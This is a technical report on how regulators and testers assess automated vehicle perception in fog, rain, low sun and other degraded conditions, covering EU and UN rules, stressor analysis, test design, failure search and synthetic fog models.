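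If the maker excludes fog from the operating domain, the authority no longer has to test how the shuttle drives in it. But the shuttle must still recognise the limits of its domain, and the regulation lists the conditions it has to be able to recognise, including:

- rain and snow
- time of day and light intensity
- fog and mist

The shuttle must also anticipate leaving the domain. When it reaches the boundary, it has to stop in the safest possible place, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared, and warn its operator if it has one. At that rate, a vehicle travelling at 50 kilometres per hour needs 24 metres to stop, plus the distance it covers while looking for a safe place. The regulation therefore supports the two tests that a maker still needs after excluding fog from the domain: whether the vehicle recognises fog in time, and how well it perceives while leaving the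 domain.

### Overall risk and risk in each scenario

The EU regulation also requires the maker to set a limit on the remaining risk. It gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one in ten million hours, for bringing a system to market. By the rule of three, a maker would need about 30 million hours without a death to show with 95% confidence that a system meets this figure. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each working ten hours a day, would take about five and a half years to log those hours, which, like test mileage, would still provide little evidence about safety in fog.

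A vehicle can also meet an overall target while being dangerous in fog. Suppose human drivers have the same risk in all weather, and a shuttle has 30% less risk than they do in clear weather but ten times their risk in fog. With fog in 0.5% of its hours, its overall risk is

0.995 × 0.7 + 0.005 × 10 ≈ 0.75

or about 25% below the human level. This shuttle would satisfy the regulation's requirement that the system not increase risk overall. But the maker also has to show that the system doesn't increase risk in each of the safety-relevant scenarios, and in fog the shuttle fails.

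This second requirement is the regulation's best protection against a misleading average, but it works only if the maker's list of scenarios, which the authority checks, includes fog. The regulation's definition of critical scenarios mentions heavy rain and low sun that dazzles cameras, so a maker would have trouble justifying a list without them. Fog appears in a different definition, as one of the disturbances that can cause a hazard when nothing is broken.

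The people who assess the safety concept must be competent in two industry standards: ISO 26262, which covers faults, and the preliminary version of ISO 21448, which covers performance without faults. The EU regulation doesn't require makers to follow ISO 21448, but an assessor who knows it will probably ask which triggering conditions the maker looked for and how.

### Valet parking and the smallest relevant object

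*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added tests for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself without a driver. Under the small-series scheme, makers could register at most 1,500 fully automated vehicles of each type per year in the EU. The amendment, in force since late March 2026, is meant to remove that limit for cars with automated valet parking. The car may travel at up to 30 kilometres per hour and must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its path.

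In one of the new tests, the authority puts the "smallest relevant object" in the car's path in up to eight kinds of location, such as behind a curve or at the bottom of a ramp, and checks that the car stops. The maker specifies this object, which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the feature can detect. Read literally, this definition is circular. If a system can't detect a crawling toddler, the maker could specify a taller child, and the car could pass.

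An authority has grounds to refuse, because the 2022 regulation calls for special attention to children and prams in car parks and states that visibility there may be poor. The authority also sets the pass and fail criteria for valet parking and can add conditions to the test. The test specifies no light level, so an authority that wants to know whether the car detects a small child in a dim corner has to add low light as a condition.

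### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems in many fields to be appropriately accurate and robust, and as resilient as possible to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. A perception system that works only in good light would probably have difficulty meeting these requirements if people use it in poor light, but the article doesn't specify any stressors or a pass mark.

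The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

Article 15 of the AI Act has little direct effect on vehicles that need type approval. The Act leaves them to vehicle legislation and requires the Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. A shuttle maker should therefore prepare for Regulation 2022/1426 first.

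### What the UN rules require

The two UN texts come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), where governments agree on common vehicle rules. The GTR took roughly ten years to finalise, according to Sidley. At the forum's March 2026 session, Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, includes the session report on its page *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

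According to Sidley, the draft GTR as of early 2026 requires the maker to state the conditions the system is meant for, including weather and lighting. The system has to detect and respond to objects and events that matter for driving, and its driving must not cause a collision. The draft sets no numerical performance requirements. The maker combines evidence from simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, and has to show that its simulations are credible. Authorities can ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests.

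AAMVA, the association of North American motor vehicle administrators, describes the weather and lighting in the draft as conditions in which the maker has validated safe operation. A maker that includes fog in its vehicle's operating domain therefore needs some evidence that the vehicle operates safely in fog. This evidence could come from a track test with measured visibility, a simulation or road recordings. The amount required depends on the authority.

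The draft also requires a vehicle to manage the boundary of its operating domain safely and, where necessary, stop in a low-risk state, according to a summary by the US consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026). AAMVA wants stronger wording to ensure that vehicles operate only in the conditions for which they were designed and validated. Governments had not settled the details by autumn 2026. In September, the United Kingdom submitted a paper that raised open questions about what a vehicle must do after stopping in a low-risk state and offered three options for what one class of system should record after leaving its domain. GlobalAutoRegs lists the paper among the documents for an October meeting in Sydney.

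### When the UN rules take effect

In early December 2026, no maker could yet obtain an approval under Regulation No. 185. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July 2026, and it becomes law six months later unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported at the time of the vote that the rules would enter into force in about a month, but the treaty procedure for this regulation takes longer.

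Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's approvals. The GTR falls under a separate 1998 agreement, which the United States has joined. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, explains that each member is expected to start a process to bring a GTR into its own law, and must give written notice if it decides it can't. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not adopt the text, although it may influence what US regulators expect from a safety case.

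NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, which may include chapters on safety cases and testing. It is accepting comments until 31 July 2027, so American makers are unlikely to see a final version before then. China's representative told a UN working group in January 2026 that China was basing a national regulation on the draft GTR, with more detailed provisions. A maker that sells in several countries may therefore still face fixed tests in some of them.

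Authorities that apply Regulation No. 185 from its first day may have no official guidance. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) shows that the forum expects to vote on its guidance in March 2027, about two months after the regulation could take effect. Another British paper in the October documents lists requirements in the regulation that have no matching assessment provision, and some assessment provisions that match no requirement. Governments plan at least two rounds of amendments, but until they fix these mismatches, each authority has to work out for itself what evidence is enough.

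### Model updates and end-to-end driving

Two proposals from October 2026 could determine whether future amendments include perception tests. The Netherlands suggested regulating AI in vehicles through an "AI management system", a set of audited processes for data, model development, testing and updates. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, makers would then not need AI tests specific to each product or a new approval whenever they update a model.

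The proposal has practical appeal because makers may update their software many times a year and an authority can't repeat a full approval each time. But retraining can change how a model performs on degraded images, so a maker could follow every process correctly and still release an update that misses more people in fog than the previous version. A sensible compromise would be to skip the full approval but require the maker to rerun a fixed set of stress tests after every retraining and notify the authority if any result gets worse.

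Japan raised the problem of end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to driving decisions. It is concerned that accidents are hard to investigate when outsiders can't see how the model reaches a decision. Stress testing is also harder if the model produces only steering and braking commands, because there is no list of detected pedestrians to compare with human labels and the tester can't calculate a miss rate. The tester has to score the driving instead, as Lambertenghi and colleagues did when they counted how many roads DAVE-2 completed in fog. A maximum miss rate would therefore be an unworkable requirement for these systems, but regulators could require any design to avoid a pedestrian dummy in fog.

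### Fixed tests or safety cases

The UN draft requires an automated system to be as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Consumer Reports argues that this comparison isn't enough without objective criteria, and would like regulators to set more of them in advance. For example, a careful driver slows down in fog, and stops or doesn't set out if the fog is very thick. This gives a tester some idea of how the vehicle should behave, but it doesn't specify the visibility at which to test the vehicle or how many misses count as a failure.

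With a fixed test, every car faces the same dummy at the same speed in the same darkness, so buyers can compare the results and makers know what they have to achieve. A regulator can buy a car years later and repeat the test, which matters most in the United States, where no authority approves cars before they go on sale. Such tests also have public support. In a December 2024 Consumer Reports survey of 2,130 US adults, 59% strongly supported a "vision test" for automated vehicles and another 20% somewhat supported one. But a single pass proves little. If a vehicle brakes for the dummy in all five night runs, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is still 45%.

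Carmakers can also train for a fixed test. If they know the dummy, its clothes and the lighting, they can collect thousands of images of exactly that scene. A car that has learned to stop for dummies at night will probably stop for more people at night too, so this training is a problem only when the improvement is limited to the test.

The EU regulation reduces this risk by having the authority choose the test parameters. An authority could also run both the published test and a variation that the maker hasn't seen, with the dummy in a different coat or coming from the other side. If the car passes the published test but repeatedly fails the variation, its perception system is probably overfitted to the published one.

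Fixed tests are also slow to change and cover few conditions. FMVSS 127 does not require tests in fog, and a new standard for fog would need a way to produce the same fog on every test track. A safety case can cover fog now, with evidence suited to the vehicle. A shuttle that relies on cameras needs different tests from one with radar, and a robot in a dusty quarry needs tests that no general standard would include.

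The weakness of a safety case is that it depends on someone's judgment, and authorities can reasonably disagree about how much risk to accept. Suppose a maker reports that its detector found a pedestrian in fog in all of 60 independent encounters, which is enough to support an upper limit of 5% on the miss rate. One authority might accept this for a slow shuttle, while another might require a limit of 0.1%, which is 50 times stricter, for an identical shuttle.

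Under the 1958 agreement, a maker could apply to the less demanding authority, and other members would recognise the approval. Switzerland asked whether the regulation's competence requirements also applied to authorities that receive a vehicle approved elsewhere. The United Kingdom replied that they applied only to the authority that grants the approval. Safety in one country may therefore depend on the skill of an assessor in another. Detailed guidance would reduce the differences between authorities, especially if it included an example of adequate evidence for a claim about performance in bad weather.

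In the United States, makers certify their own vehicles, so a maker might be the only judge of its own safety case. Consumer Reports warns that the safety case could then become a "documentation exercise", and wants NHTSA or an independent expert to assess each one. It also wants makers that submit a safety case to keep meeting existing safety standards.

Regulators can combine approaches, as the EU regulation does with fixed limits for cut-ins, tests chosen by an authority, and a safety case from the manufacturer for the remaining conditions. The regulation would be stronger with a short list of compulsory degraded conditions, such as night, heavy rain and low sun, each with a severity in physical units and a minimum number of runs. These tests would catch the worst systems and give assessors in different countries a common starting point. They couldn't replace the safety case, because no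 short list would include every condition on every route.

### Monitoring vehicles after approval

Both the EU regulation and the UN texts require makers to monitor their vehicles in service and report safety problems, which could reveal weaknesses that tests and assessors missed. Consumer Reports wants US crash reports to state whether the vehicle was outside its operating domain. It also wants makers to report how many miles their systems drive, because crash counts mean little without mileage. For crashes in fog, the relevant mileage is the distance driven in fog.

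Crashes are rare, so regulators are also looking for earlier warning signs. GlobalAutoRegs summarises research that the Commission presented in October 2026 on measures such as the distance to the vehicle ahead. On a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, that distance separated crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.883, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Time to collision reached 0.832.

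These measures are incomplete if the vehicle calculates them from its own perception. When a detector misses a pedestrian in fog and the car passes half a metre away, the software records no near miss because it has no detected pedestrian to measure the distance to. A fleet with poor perception could even report fewer near misses than one with good perception. To find these cases, the maker has to keep some raw recordings from foggy drives and have people label the pedestrians.

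## Choosing which conditions to test and how severe

To turn an operating domain into a finite list of tests, a tester lists everything that could degrade the input and keeps what can occur and do harm. The tester then gives each remaining stressor a few severities in physical units and picks a small set of combinations. A computer search can then look for failures between the chosen test points. Even a careful list will have gaps, so testers have to update it after incidents in service. The shuttle whose domain includes night and fog with an optical range of 100 metres or more is a useful example because the EU regulation leaves most of these choices to the shuttle's maker and the approval authority.

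### Listing stressors with guide words

A tester who lists stressors from memory will think of fog, rain and night, but may miss a railing that throws striped shadows across a crossing. Hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, makes the search systematic. Analysts divide a system into parts and list each part's parameters, such as the pressure in a pipe. They pair each parameter with each of a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse", and ask what each combination would mean and whether it could do harm.

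In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied the method to computer vision. They divided the path from light source to software into seven locations: light sources, the medium the light travels through, single objects, groups of objects, the camera's optics, its electronics and the algorithm. They also added ten guide words for space and time to the seven standard ones. The table shows five of the resulting entries.

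| Location and parameter | Guide word | Meaning | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light source, intensity | More | Light stronger than expected | Overexposed objects |
| Object, texture | No | Uniform surface | No reliable match between two images |
| Objects, reflectance | Close | Reflecting object nearer than expected | Algorithm takes a mirrored scene for real |
| Objects, positions | Spatial periodic | Similar objects in a regular pattern | Algorithm confuses one object with another |
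| Electronics, exposure | Less | Exposure shorter than expected | Loss of dark details |

Fog comes from applying "less" to the medium's transparency, and the railing's shadow from applying "spatial periodic" to a light source.

The 52 parameters and 17 guide words gave 884 combinations. At least three people covered each location, and the analysis took a year. Some combinations had no sensible meaning and others had several, so the final checklist has 947 entries. Six experts then picked out the entries that matter for stereo vision, which estimates distance by comparing images from two cameras. They kept 289, rejected 552 and couldn't judge the other 106 from existing test images.

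The experts looked for these 289 hazards in three popular test sets. KITTI, a collection of street scenes, contained 76 of them, or 26%. Two indoor collections contained 57 and 34. Each missing hazard in effect describes a test image that somebody should add.

To check that the hazards make vision harder, the experts outlined them in the images, and Zendel and colleagues ran six stereo algorithms on all three collections. In all 18 cases, the share of pixels with a wrong distance was higher inside the outlines, at 1.05 to 2.23 times the share in the whole image. Boxes of the same size in random places had about the same error as the whole image, so the size of the areas doesn't explain the difference. The KITTI results are less reliable because only 37% of the pixels inside the outlines had a correct distance to compare with. The laser scanner that supplied those distances also has trouble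 with reflections and dark surfaces. Any stress test can have this problem if the stressor also affects the sensor that provides the right answers.

The experiment shows that experts with a checklist can find difficult places in an image, but it can't show that the checklist is complete. *CV-HAZOP* is a starting point, and testers still have to interpret each entry for their own system. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which uses a version of HAZOP for software, warns that the results depend on how creatively the analysts apply the guide words.

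### Grouping stressors by physical mechanism

A few hundred relevant entries are still too many to test separately. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) shortens the list by grouping causes by how they disturb each type of sensor. For a camera, fog and falling snow both reduce contrast, while low sun and oncoming headlights both saturate the image. The tester can then use one cause to represent each group, provided it is at least as severe as anything in the operating domain.

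The groups differ between sensors. Raindrops weaken the echo a lidar receives from a pedestrian and also send back echoes of their own. When their echoes are stronger than the pedestrian's, false points appear in front of the pedestrian, and the lidar can fail to detect the pedestrian at all. A camera test in fog therefore can't replace a lidar test in rain.

Two stressors with similar physical effects can still affect a trained model differently. A detector trained on thousands of foggy images and a dozen snowy ones may handle fog but fail in snow at the same contrast. ISO's *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems — Scenario based safety evaluation framework* (2022), known as ISO 34502, covers motorways and similar roads, and its annex of perception-related scenarios takes the same physics-based approach. The standard deliberately leaves the weaknesses of a particular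 machine learning algorithm to a separate analysis of the system. This makes the scenarios reusable for other vehicles, but a tester also has to check which conditions are rare in the training data, and should try a few images of every stressor in a group before dropping any.

### Linking stressors to the domain and to harm

For every remaining stressor, the tester records whether the system can meet it and what could happen then. The shuttle's list might include these entries:

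| Stressor | Can the shuttle meet it? | Possible harm | Test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Yes, including thicker fog while it leaves its domain | Late detection of a pedestrian on a crossing | Yes |
| Low sun | Yes, on the eastbound road in the morning | Missing a pedestrian in front of the sun | Yes |
| Dirt on the lens | Yes, anywhere | Missing anyone in the hidden part of the view | Yes |
| Faded shop signs | Yes | None, because the shuttle doesn't read them | No |
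| Late camera flash | No, because the camera has no flash | None | No |

The Japanese framework links each disturbance to possible harm by combining it with a traffic situation. For example, it considers the lidar's rain problem in scenes where a car cuts in, the car ahead brakes, or a pedestrian crosses.

*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues at the University of York, 2025) proposes a way to turn such a list into requirements. It builds on situation coverage, which measures how many of the situations a system could meet are included in its tests. *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) describes a test generator that counts how often each situation has occurred and directs the next batch of tests towards the gaps. The count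 also helps a tester decide when to stop, but it depends on how the situations are divided up. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019) divides them along three dimensions, all of them distances, which the researchers picked mostly because they were easy to implement.

Shahbeigi and colleagues apply the idea to 22 factors that degrade a camera, in five groups: manufacturing, ageing, use, environment and interactions with the rest of the vehicle. Each factor has two or three states. A lens scratch, for example, can be insignificant, tolerable or bad enough to impair detection. The grids for the five groups contain 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 situations, or 252 in total. Each situation then becomes part of a requirement. For example, the AMLAS requirement to find pedestrians near a crossing from 50 metres away would apply in every listed situation, so good average performance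 across them would not satisfy it.

Nearly all the reduction comes from keeping the groups separate, since combining all five grids would give about 81 million situations. Rules about which factors occur together remove only 36, all in the use group. Keeping the groups separate also means that factors from different groups are never combined. Scratches are in the use group and low light is in the environment group, so no situation has a scratched lens scattering headlights at night. The table also lacks fog and rain, which the shuttle's tester would have to add from a list such as *CV-HAZOP*. The proposal leaves out factors that only delay or drop frames, although these can also make a tracker lose a pedestrian. It is a position paper with illustrative expert judgements, and no experiment has shown that the method finds more failures.

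### Setting severities in physical units

Three levels per stressor are a reasonable minimum: the edge of normal conditions, the limit of the domain (or the worst case expected on the route), and something beyond it. The level beyond the limit matters because the shuttle may need half a minute to leave its domain, and because a detector that passes at the limit could fail just past it. The shuttle's tester might choose these:

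| Stressor and unit | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, optical range | 1,000 m | 100 m | 50 m |
| Rain | 1 mm/h | 10 mm/h | 20 mm/h |
| Low sun, angle from the camera's axis | 60° | 20° | 5° |
| Dirt, share of the image covered | 1% | 10% | 30% |
| Occlusion, share of the pedestrian hidden | 10% | 40% | 70% |

Each fog severity also needs to be tested at a specified distance from the pedestrian. At 50 kilometres per hour, with a half-second delay and braking at 4 metres per second squared, the shuttle needs about 31 metres to stop. At that distance, a pedestrian keeps about 91% of their contrast against the background in the lightest fog, 40% at the domain limit and 16% in the thickest. If the detector passes when visibility is 100 metres and fails when it is 50, the tester can add a test at 75 to narrow down where failures start.

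Clothing also affects the result. A pedestrian in a bright orange jacket would make a fog test much too easy. To represent the worst case, the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association uses targets the same colour as their background, such as grey on asphalt or white on snow.

Weather records show how often each level occurs. ISO's *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems — Scenario evaluation and test case generation* (2025) calls this "exposure" and suggests measuring it as a frequency in real driving. The tester has to count how often visibility falls within a range, because the chance that it is exactly 73 metres is zero. Suppose a weather station near the route reports visibility below 50 metres in one of the shuttle's operating hours per year. A fleet of 50 shuttles on similar routes would encounter a total of 50 such hours per year. If the route follows a river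 and the station stands on a hill, the true number is probably higher.

The tester can calculate the sun's position from the date, the time and the direction of the road, then use cloud records to estimate how often it shines. Cleaning logs are a better source than weather records for dirt, as are recordings from the route for occlusion. These frequencies help the tester decide which tests to run first and how much weight to give each result. A rare level may still need a test, since the same standard notes that scenarios at the boundary of the domain can be more critical than others.

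### Limiting the number of combinations

Five stressors at three levels give 3⁵ = 243 combinations. If the tester wants to show a miss rate below 5% in each, which takes about 60 independent encounters without a miss, the shuttle needs 14,580 encounters. A pairwise design is much smaller. It includes every combination of levels for any two stressors at least once, but not every combination of three or more. Any two stressors have nine combinations of levels, so no such design can have fewer than nine tests. Eleven are enough:

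| Test | Fog | Rain | Low sun | Dirt | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 11 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

At 60 encounters each, the 11 tests need 660 encounters. But they include only 110 of the 270 possible combinations of three levels, or 41%. For example, no test combines thick fog, very low sun and a mostly hidden pedestrian. Test 11 has the fog and the sun, but the pedestrian is hardly hidden. Test 8 has the sun and the mostly hidden pedestrian but thinner fog, and tests 9 and 10 have the fog and the mostly hidden pedestrian without the very low sun.

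That missing combination may well be the most dangerous. According to the formula in the Japanese framework, the brightness that a camera receives from an object in fog is

*L* = *L*₀e^(−*σd*) + *L*f(1 − e^(−*σd*))

where *L*₀ is the object's own brightness, *L*f is the brightness of the background, *d* is the distance and *σ* is about 3 divided by the optical range. The first part fades with distance while the second grows into a bright veil. Low sun makes the veil brighter and can saturate the image, and a parked van hides the pedestrian's legs, so the detector has only a pale head and shoulders to work with. ISO 34502 gives a similar warning that several mild factors can add up to a severe case, with the example of snow, poor light and a car that cuts in aggressively. The tester should add such combinations by hand wherever one stressor removes the information that would help with another.

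A failure in a pairwise test is also hard to explain. Test 11 is the only one that combines thick fog with very low sun, but it also has heavy rain and some dirt, so a failure there could have several causes. Changing one stressor at a time also takes 11 tests, and test 1 belongs to both sets, so running both sets takes 21 tests. The single changes show what each stressor does alone, which makes it possible to check whether the combinations in the pairwise tests do more harm than the single effects would suggest.

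### Searching for failures

A grid also represents changes over time poorly. Rain disturbs a lidar differently in every sweep, and a failure may occur only after a particular sequence of disturbances. Adaptive stress testing, which engineers first used on aircraft collision avoidance systems, searches for such sequences. An algorithm repeatedly chooses a disturbance, observes how the system responds and learns which choices lead to failure.

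Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022), in *How Do We Fail?*, used the method on software that detects vehicles in lidar data, tracks them and predicts where they will go. They took 123 recordings of real driving in clear weather, each 20 seconds long, and added simulated rain, which removes some lidar points, shifts others and creates false ones. The search earns a reward at each time step:

- 0 if the system has failed
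- log *p* if it hasn't, where *p* is the probability of the chosen disturbance in the rain simulator
- a large penalty if the recording ends without a failure

Since *p* is less than one, log *p* is negative, and an unlikely disturbance lowers the score more than a likely one. Adding the logarithms is the same as multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely sequence that causes a failure gets the best score. In a simpler experiment, where each lidar point on one vehicle had a 10% chance of vanishing, every extra missing point made a sequence nine times less likely. The search found that removing just 15 points at one moment almost reversed the vehicle's estimated direction.

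In the rain experiments, the tracker failed if it lost a vehicle or misplaced it by more than 2 metres. A prediction failed if even the best of the five most confident guesses ended more than 15 metres from the vehicle's true position. Delecki and colleagues ignored failures that also occurred without rain. They compared the search with random rain, giving each method up to 2,000 tries per recording. The table gives the share of recordings in which each method found a failure.

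| Method | Rain of 5–15 mm/h | Rain of 20–40 mm/h |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 22.1% | 25.1% |
| Adaptive | 31.7% | 51.2% |

All of these were tracking failures. When the researchers counted only prediction failures, in the lighter rain, the search found them in 29.3% of recordings, compared with 21.9% for random rain. In one case, the rain made a car that was accelerating straight ahead seem to turn across the automated vehicle's path, which could make the vehicle brake hard unnecessarily. A test that scores each image separately could easily miss this failure, because the detector may find the car in every frame.

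The comparison somewhat favours the adaptive search because it took 90 minutes per recording, while random rain took 60. An attack that deletes the points a detector relies on most found failures in 69.1% of recordings. However, it removed about 8% of the points on the affected vehicle, compared with less than 0.1% for the adaptive search, and real rain is unlikely to concentrate its effect on one car in that way.

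This kind of search tends to find the same failure repeatedly, a weakness that later methods address. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) trains a generative model to produce a range of disturbances that lead to failure. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) evaluates a search tool by the number and variety of failures it finds, since two scenes may differ only in the angle of a suitcase. It also recreates the failing scenes in the real world to see whether the model gives the same description.

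### Why search results are not failure rates

The percentages in the table are shares of recordings in which a method found at least one failure in up to 2,000 tries. If the tracker failed on one in 1,000 random rain patterns, the chance of at least one failure in 2,000 random tries would be 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. The table would then show about 86% for a system that fails 0.1% of the time. An adaptive search distorts the figure further because it returns to patterns that came close to failure. "Most likely" also means most likely under the rain simulator, so the result doesn't depend on how often it rains 40 millimetres an hour on a given route.

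For the same reason, the rule of three can't be applied to a search that finds no failures, because the rule needs independent trials from the conditions of use. The search may have missed the conditions that cause failures.

*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) treats finding failures and estimating their probability as separate tasks. Importance sampling estimates the probability by testing dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then correcting for it. Each failure gets the weight *p*/*q*, where *p* is how often the condition occurs in use and *q* is how often the tester chose it. If heavy rain makes up 1% of the shuttle's driving but half of its tests, each failure in heavy rain counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 failures. A detector that fails in 10% of the heavy-rain tests and in no others has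 a raw failure rate of 5% but a corrected rate of 0.1%. The corrected rate depends on the estimate of *p*, so errors in the weather records carry over into it.

A search is still worth running, because one realistic failure disproves a claim that the system always copes with rain. The tester can then add that failure to the fixed list and measure how often it occurs with independent trials.

### Stressors that nobody listed

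Two teams that list stressors separately can roughly estimate how many they have both missed. Suppose one team lists 40, the other lists 35, and 28 appear on both lists. The capture-recapture method, which biologists use to estimate animal populations, gives a total of 40 × 35 ÷ 28 = 50. The teams have listed 47 between them, so about three are missing. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to overlook the same obscure stressors.

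Comparing published lists also helps identify missing conditions. Shahbeigi and colleagues started from a list of factors that leaves out reflections that create ghost objects, but *CV-HAZOP* has an entry for an algorithm mistaking a mirrored scene for a real one. ISO 34502 also suggests testing randomly selected scenarios as evidence about unknown hazards. However, a simulator can vary only the conditions programmed into it, so random tests find unexpected combinations more readily than unexpected stressors.

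The remaining conditions have to be found through experience. Zendel and colleagues planned to update their checklist with lessons from systems in operation, and the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association wants makers to record events that nobody could have foreseen but that a better system could have prevented. ISO 21448 has a clause on watching for such problems after release.

Suppose the shuttle brakes hard beside a new glass office block because its camera has detected a reflected pedestrian. The tester saves the recording, identifies the location (objects) and parameter (reflectance), and goes through the guide words again. "More" leads to a wet road that reflects people at night, and "faster" leads to a reflected cyclist who seems to ride straight at the shuttle. The tester must then check each new entry against the domain and assign it a possible harm and a severity, as with the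 original entries.

Incident reports leave out most harmless misses, so the maker should also look for a shared cause among the misses in its labelled recordings. The recordings should include a random sample of ordinary drives as well as foggy ones, since an unlisted stressor can appear in any weather.

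## Producing degraded inputs and checking that they are realistic

The shuttle's tester now has a list of conditions, such as a pedestrian 31 metres away in fog with an optical range of 100 metres, and needs sensor data that shows them. The easiest method is to add fog to clear images with software and reuse the human labels. This is a fair test only if the artificial fog affects the detector as real fog would, and often it doesn't. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) found that models ranked much the same on artificial snow as in real snow, but that their scores on artificial fog were a poor guide to their performance in real fog.

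### Five sources of degraded data

| Source | Cost | Control over severity | Labels | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered images | Very low | Exact, if distances are known | Reused from the clear image | Omits any effect that nobody programmed |
| Simulator | Low once built | Exact | Automatic | The whole scene is artificial |
| Fog or rain chamber | High | Good within a narrow range | By hand | Short distances and few scenes |
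| Test track | High | Partial | By hand, with known positions | Uneven artificial rain, long waits for natural fog |
| Real bad weather | High | None | By hand | Few recordings, and hard to label |

Recordings made in real bad weather are the standard for judging other degraded inputs, but they are scarce. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* cites the Foggy Driving test set, which has 101 images. For *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, Mohamed and Huang (2026) gathered 1,140 real foggy images from an existing dataset and set most aside for training and validation, leaving only about 170 for testing.

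Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan explain in *Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems* that the cost of labelling keeps manual test sets small. Labels are also unreliable in thick fog. If neither the labeller nor the detector sees a pedestrian, nobody draws a box and the detector's miss isn't counted. For *A Multi-purpose Realistic Haze Benchmark with Quantifiable Haze Levels and Ground Truth*, Narayanan, Hu and colleagues (2022) paired real hazy images with haze-free ones and measured the haze density on site. With such pairs, a tester can first find the objects in the clear image.

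Testers can produce fog in a chamber instead of waiting for the weather. *AdverseWeatherFusion Supplement* (2020) describes chamber recordings at visibilities of about 30, 40 and 50 metres under eight lighting conditions. The researchers labelled 1,500 randomly chosen frames, but only with two-dimensional boxes, because the lidar worked too poorly in fog and rain to support three-dimensional ones. They recorded few rain scenes because the chamber's water supply was limited.

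A simulator can render the same scene with and without bad weather, which suits contrastive tests. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) tested drone detectors on such pairs, and every adverse condition lowered the average score. The added errors were mostly missed drones, with few extra false alarms. But a simulated dataset may lack what a particular tester needs. *FogDrive* (2026) offers camera and lidar data at three calibrated fog densities, but its first version has no pedestrian labels, so the shuttle's maker couldn't use it to measure how many people a detector misses.

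### The standard fog model

For every pixel, most physics-based fog software uses the same formula as the Japanese framework:

seen brightness = true brightness × *t* + haze brightness × (1 − *t*), where *t* = e^(−*βd*)

Here *d* is the distance to the object and *t* is the share of its light that gets through the fog. The second term is daylight that the fog scatters into the camera. The fog's density, *β*, is about 3 divided by the visibility (the optical range), because visibility is defined as the distance at which 5% of the light remains.

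For a visibility of 100 metres, *β* is about 0.03 per metre. If two surfaces are equally far away, the haze adds the same amount to both, so the difference between them shrinks to *t* times its original size. Suppose a pedestrian in a dark coat with a brightness of 0.20 stands against a wall with a brightness of 0.60, and the haze has a brightness of 0.80:

| Distance | Contrast left | Coat | Wall | Difference |
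|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 100% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 10 m | 74% | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| 25 m | 47% | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| 50 m | 22% | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| 100 m | 5% | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.02 |

A uniform grey overlay, which mixes the same share of grey into every pixel, is therefore wrong. With 53% grey, every object keeps 47% of its contrast, which is right for a pedestrian 25 metres away. But a pedestrian at 10 metres should keep 74%, and one at 50 metres only 22%. The overlay makes near pedestrians too hard to detect and distant ones too easy. These errors can cancel out, so the overall miss rate may look right even though the test undercounts misses at long range, where a fast car most needs detections.

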